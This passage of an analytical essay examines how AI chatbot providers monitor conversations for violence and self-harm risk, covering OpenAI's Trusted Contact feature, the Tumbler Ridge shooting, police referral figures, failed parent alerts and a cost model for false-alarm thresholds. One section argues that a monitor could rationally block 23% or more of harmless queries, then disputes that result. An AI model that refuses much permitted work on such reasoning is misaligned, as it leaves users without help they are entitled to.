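OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, launched in May 2026, avoids most of this load. It covers only adults whose nominated contact accepts the invitation within a week. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. A trained person reviews every case before OpenAI sends a notification.

The contact has agreed to the role and gets a link to expert guidance on how to hold a difficult conversation, so a false alarm should be less of a shock. Review raises precision by making false alarms less common, which should help keep contacts responsive. OpenAI hasn't published how often contacts get in touch with the user.

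One automated alarm triggers a warning to the user before the review and may lead to a message to the user's contact after it, and these two actions do different harms when the alarm is false. The warning is useful because ChatGPT also encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to start. But a user who gets the warning twice over a song lyric may remove the contact, and then the feature can't help when the danger is real. The threshold for the warning therefore deserves as much care as the reviewers' decision about whether to message the contact.

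### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who had described gun violence scenarios over several days. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the posts and some saw them as warning signs. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the same person allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life.

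The monitor worked in this case, and so did the first round of human review, which led to the ban. The miss came at the last stage. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explains that staff did not find "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see. A more sensitive monitor would not have changed the outcome, because staff were already reading the conversation.

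OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referrals. Staff can now treat a risk as imminent even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means and a time. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. The company had begun revising its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, and made some of the changes then. It also promised to reassess the thresholds of its automated systems periodically and to get better at recognizing banned users who return. After the police named the suspect, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its detection system had missed.

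One terrible case isn't enough to show where the referral threshold should be, because it leaves out the similar accounts whose owners hurt nobody. Suppose one of 1,000 such accounts led to an attack. Referring all 1,000 to the police would be worthwhile if the attack was more than 999 times as bad as an unneeded police report. Many people would accept 999 unneeded reports to save eight lives.

The answer also depends on whether the police could have prevented the attack. According to Ljunggren (2026), officers had earlier removed guns from the suspect's home, but the guns were later returned. A report from OpenAI might have led to a second removal, or police might only have added it to an existing file. If referrals prevented one attack in ten, an attack would have to be about 10,000 times as bad as an unneeded report for reporting to be worthwhile. Paté-Cornell argues more generally in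 *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that warning signals help only if an organization can filter them, pass them on and react to the true ones.

Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026) reports that Canada's minister asked OpenAI to apply its new rules retroactively. Doing so could identify people who may still be dangerous. It could also supply the missing number, since OpenAI would learn how many old bans meet the new criteria, and the police could say how many of those users went on to hurt someone.

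### How many referrals there are

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. Without data on outcomes, we can't estimate the precision of these referrals, meaning the share that involved real threats.

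The product has about a billion weekly users, and the police received roughly one referral for every five million of those users over three months. Even if every referral was a mistake, few users were wrongly referred, although each mistake would have been serious. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child safety reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, around 300 times as many per quarter as the police referrals. The page gives no count for referrals about violence.

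OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and links to two news reports. One is about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information on. Rijo writes that the man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody. That puts his arrest in June, so this referral can't be one of the 200. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

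*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, describes a clearer success. A man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. His lawyer said that he had never owned the guns he claimed to have bought.

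Other companies have published even less. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) found two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported a user to the police, and no published threshold for either. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including referral counts or error rates. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and to pause the account if this happens several times. Repeated false alarms would then lead to a harsher penalty, so the harm would grow with each alarm.

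### Parent alerts that never came

Public attention after Tumbler Ridge focused on a human decision. *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, found that alerts can fail at a later step. Its testers tried to trigger the alerts that OpenAI offers to parents who link their account to a teenager's. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families.

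The testers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages, each linked to a parent account. Posing as four fictional teenagers, they made explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

The institute did get four alerts in its wider testing, which ran for weeks on accounts with hundreds of prompts.

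| Test account | Prompts | Prompts that warranted crisis resources | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August launch of the teen version | 990 | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
| After the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour |

Dividing alerts by prompts would make the system look worse than it is, since a parent needs one alert about a crisis, not 541. The delays are better evidence of how well it works, because an alert that comes three days after a first disclosure may come too late. The alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation that triggered them.

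The institute concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on the severity of any one message. That would fit a monitor that accumulates evidence, as sequential tests do. Such a monitor reacts slowly to a first disclosure. *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a different explanation from OpenAI, that two accounts must stay linked for about three hours before alerts work and the testers may not have waited. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts.

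The source doesn't give the number of accounts tested. If there were five and none produced an alert, the true hit rate for accounts like these could still be as high as 45%. The test also can't show whether the monitor failed to flag the conversations or human reviewers dismissed them. Because the testers ran no harmless accounts for comparison, the test didn't measure false alerts.

The result is still serious, because OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after it saw the draft. Until then, parents who linked an account during a crisis had no way to know that the alerts weren't working yet. A parent who believes that no alert means no danger may watch less closely than a parent without the feature. The institute reports that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. These apps have far fewer users, so they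 can handle many more false alarms per user.

### The case for tolerating many false alarms

When a monitor misses a real threat, people can die, and nobody can undo that. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman apologized to the town for its "irreversible loss", DW reports. After a false alarm, a user can ask again, and a provider can restore a banned account. For a weapon that could kill thousands, even a tiny chance of preventing an attack seems to outweigh a great many refused questions.

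The cost rule supports this, perhaps too strongly. Suppose one query in 10 million comes from someone planning such an attack, and that the attack would be 100 million times as bad as a refused question. A monitor with d′ = 3 should then block 23% of all harmless queries. With a somewhat larger estimate of the harm, it should block most of them. Anyone who rejects this result as absurd must dispute at least one of the numbers behind it.

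The mistake is usually in m, which should be the harm that the block prevents. This is less than the harm of the attack, because many attackers would fail anyway and others could get the same help from another model or a library. If blocks prevented only one in ten of the attacks they seemed to stop, the best false alarm rate in this example would fall from 23% to about 7%. A better detector would lower it much further. The argument for accepting a high false alarm rate is strongest when a model gives help that nobody can find elsewhere, and it weakens once rival models can give the same help.

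Some false alarms can't be undone. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, nobody can give him back those 54 days. Even correct alerts can do harm. One of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media test lived with an abusive father and wrote that contacting him would put her life at risk. An alert about her distress would be correct, but sending it to him could make her distress worse. The cost formula assigns no cost to correct alarms, which is roughly accurate for a blocked weapons request but not for an alert to a family.

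### The case for few

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. The Tyee (2026) published an argument that they do so because the conversation feels private and free of judgment, and that the most vulnerable may go silent if a disclosure can bring the police. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, OpenAI itself warns that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, responds to the Tumbler Ridge case by calling for more openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police.

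The gain from a more sensitive monitor could disappear if people stopped writing about the danger they are in. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one nearly doubles the hit rate, from 39% to 77%. If half of the people in danger stopped writing about it, the monitor would catch about as many as before, and those who stopped would also lose the helpline number and whatever comfort the chatbot gave them.

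Nobody knows how large this effect is, and The Tyee's contributor, who does research in this area, acknowledges that no one has studied it. The effect may depend less on false alarms than on monitoring itself. A teenager who doesn't want a parent to know about self-harm has more to fear from an accurate monitor than from one that makes mistakes. A stricter threshold would reassure the novelist and the nurse, but perhaps not this teenager. Consent might do more, because an adult who has chosen a trusted contact knows who will get the message and what it will contain.

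Lost trust is easier to repair than lost privacy. Mackie's advice about explaining false alarms suggests that a provider can keep some trust by admitting mistakes promptly. But an explanation can't undo the fact that a reviewer has read what a user wrote, so privacy is a reason to send fewer conversations to human reviewers even when the provider handles each mistake well.

The arguments for accepting many false alarms and for keeping them rare are mostly about different actions. Accepting many is easiest to justify when software blocks requests for help with mass-casualty weapons, because no stranger has to read the conversation and precision doesn't affect the response. The case for keeping them rare is strongest when the provider alerts a parent, a friend or the police. A provider can accept both arguments by blocking broadly in the most dangerous subjects, showing helpline numbers freely,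 and requiring human review and a much higher probability before it contacts anyone else. Imminent threats to other people are the hardest case because both arguments apply fully.

### What an operator should measure

Most of the numbers in the extended cost model are guesses, but a provider could replace them with measurements from its own records.

1. Conversation false alarm rate, by length and by user group. Reviewers should read a random sample of flagged conversations in each length band, such as up to 10 turns, 11 to 100 and over 100, and count those that were harmless. The provider can then divide by the number of harmless conversations of that length. It should do the same for groups likely to get more false alarms, such as medical workers, fiction writers, security staff and people who write about distress. A single average would hide them.

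2. Precision at each action. The share of correct alarms should rise from the monitor's first flag to the notice that a relative receives, and again to a police referral. If it doesn't, a stage of review is adding delay and nothing else. A sample of 400 alarms is enough to measure a precision of 7% to within about 2.5 percentage points. With only about 200 police referrals a quarter, a provider could try to follow up every one. Reviewers should also reread some of the cases that each stage dismissed, since the miss in the Tumbler Ridge case happened there. At least two people should judge each case independently. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

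3. Response rate over time. For reviewers, this means how many real cases they escalate in the first and last hours of a shift, and in their first and twelfth months. For contacts and parents, it means whether they opened the message and got in touch, which a short follow-up question could establish. The provider should record the response to correct and false alarms separately, because only the first enters the formula as r. The decline may be steep, as it was in Anthropic's study of 1,053 coding testers.

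4. Return rate after an alarm. The provider should compare harmless users who got a false alarm with similar users who didn't, separately for each action and for a first, second and third alarm. It should also check what the returning users talk about. Someone who comes back every day but never mentions the subject again counts as retained in the company's figures, and may be the person whom the monitor was meant to protect.
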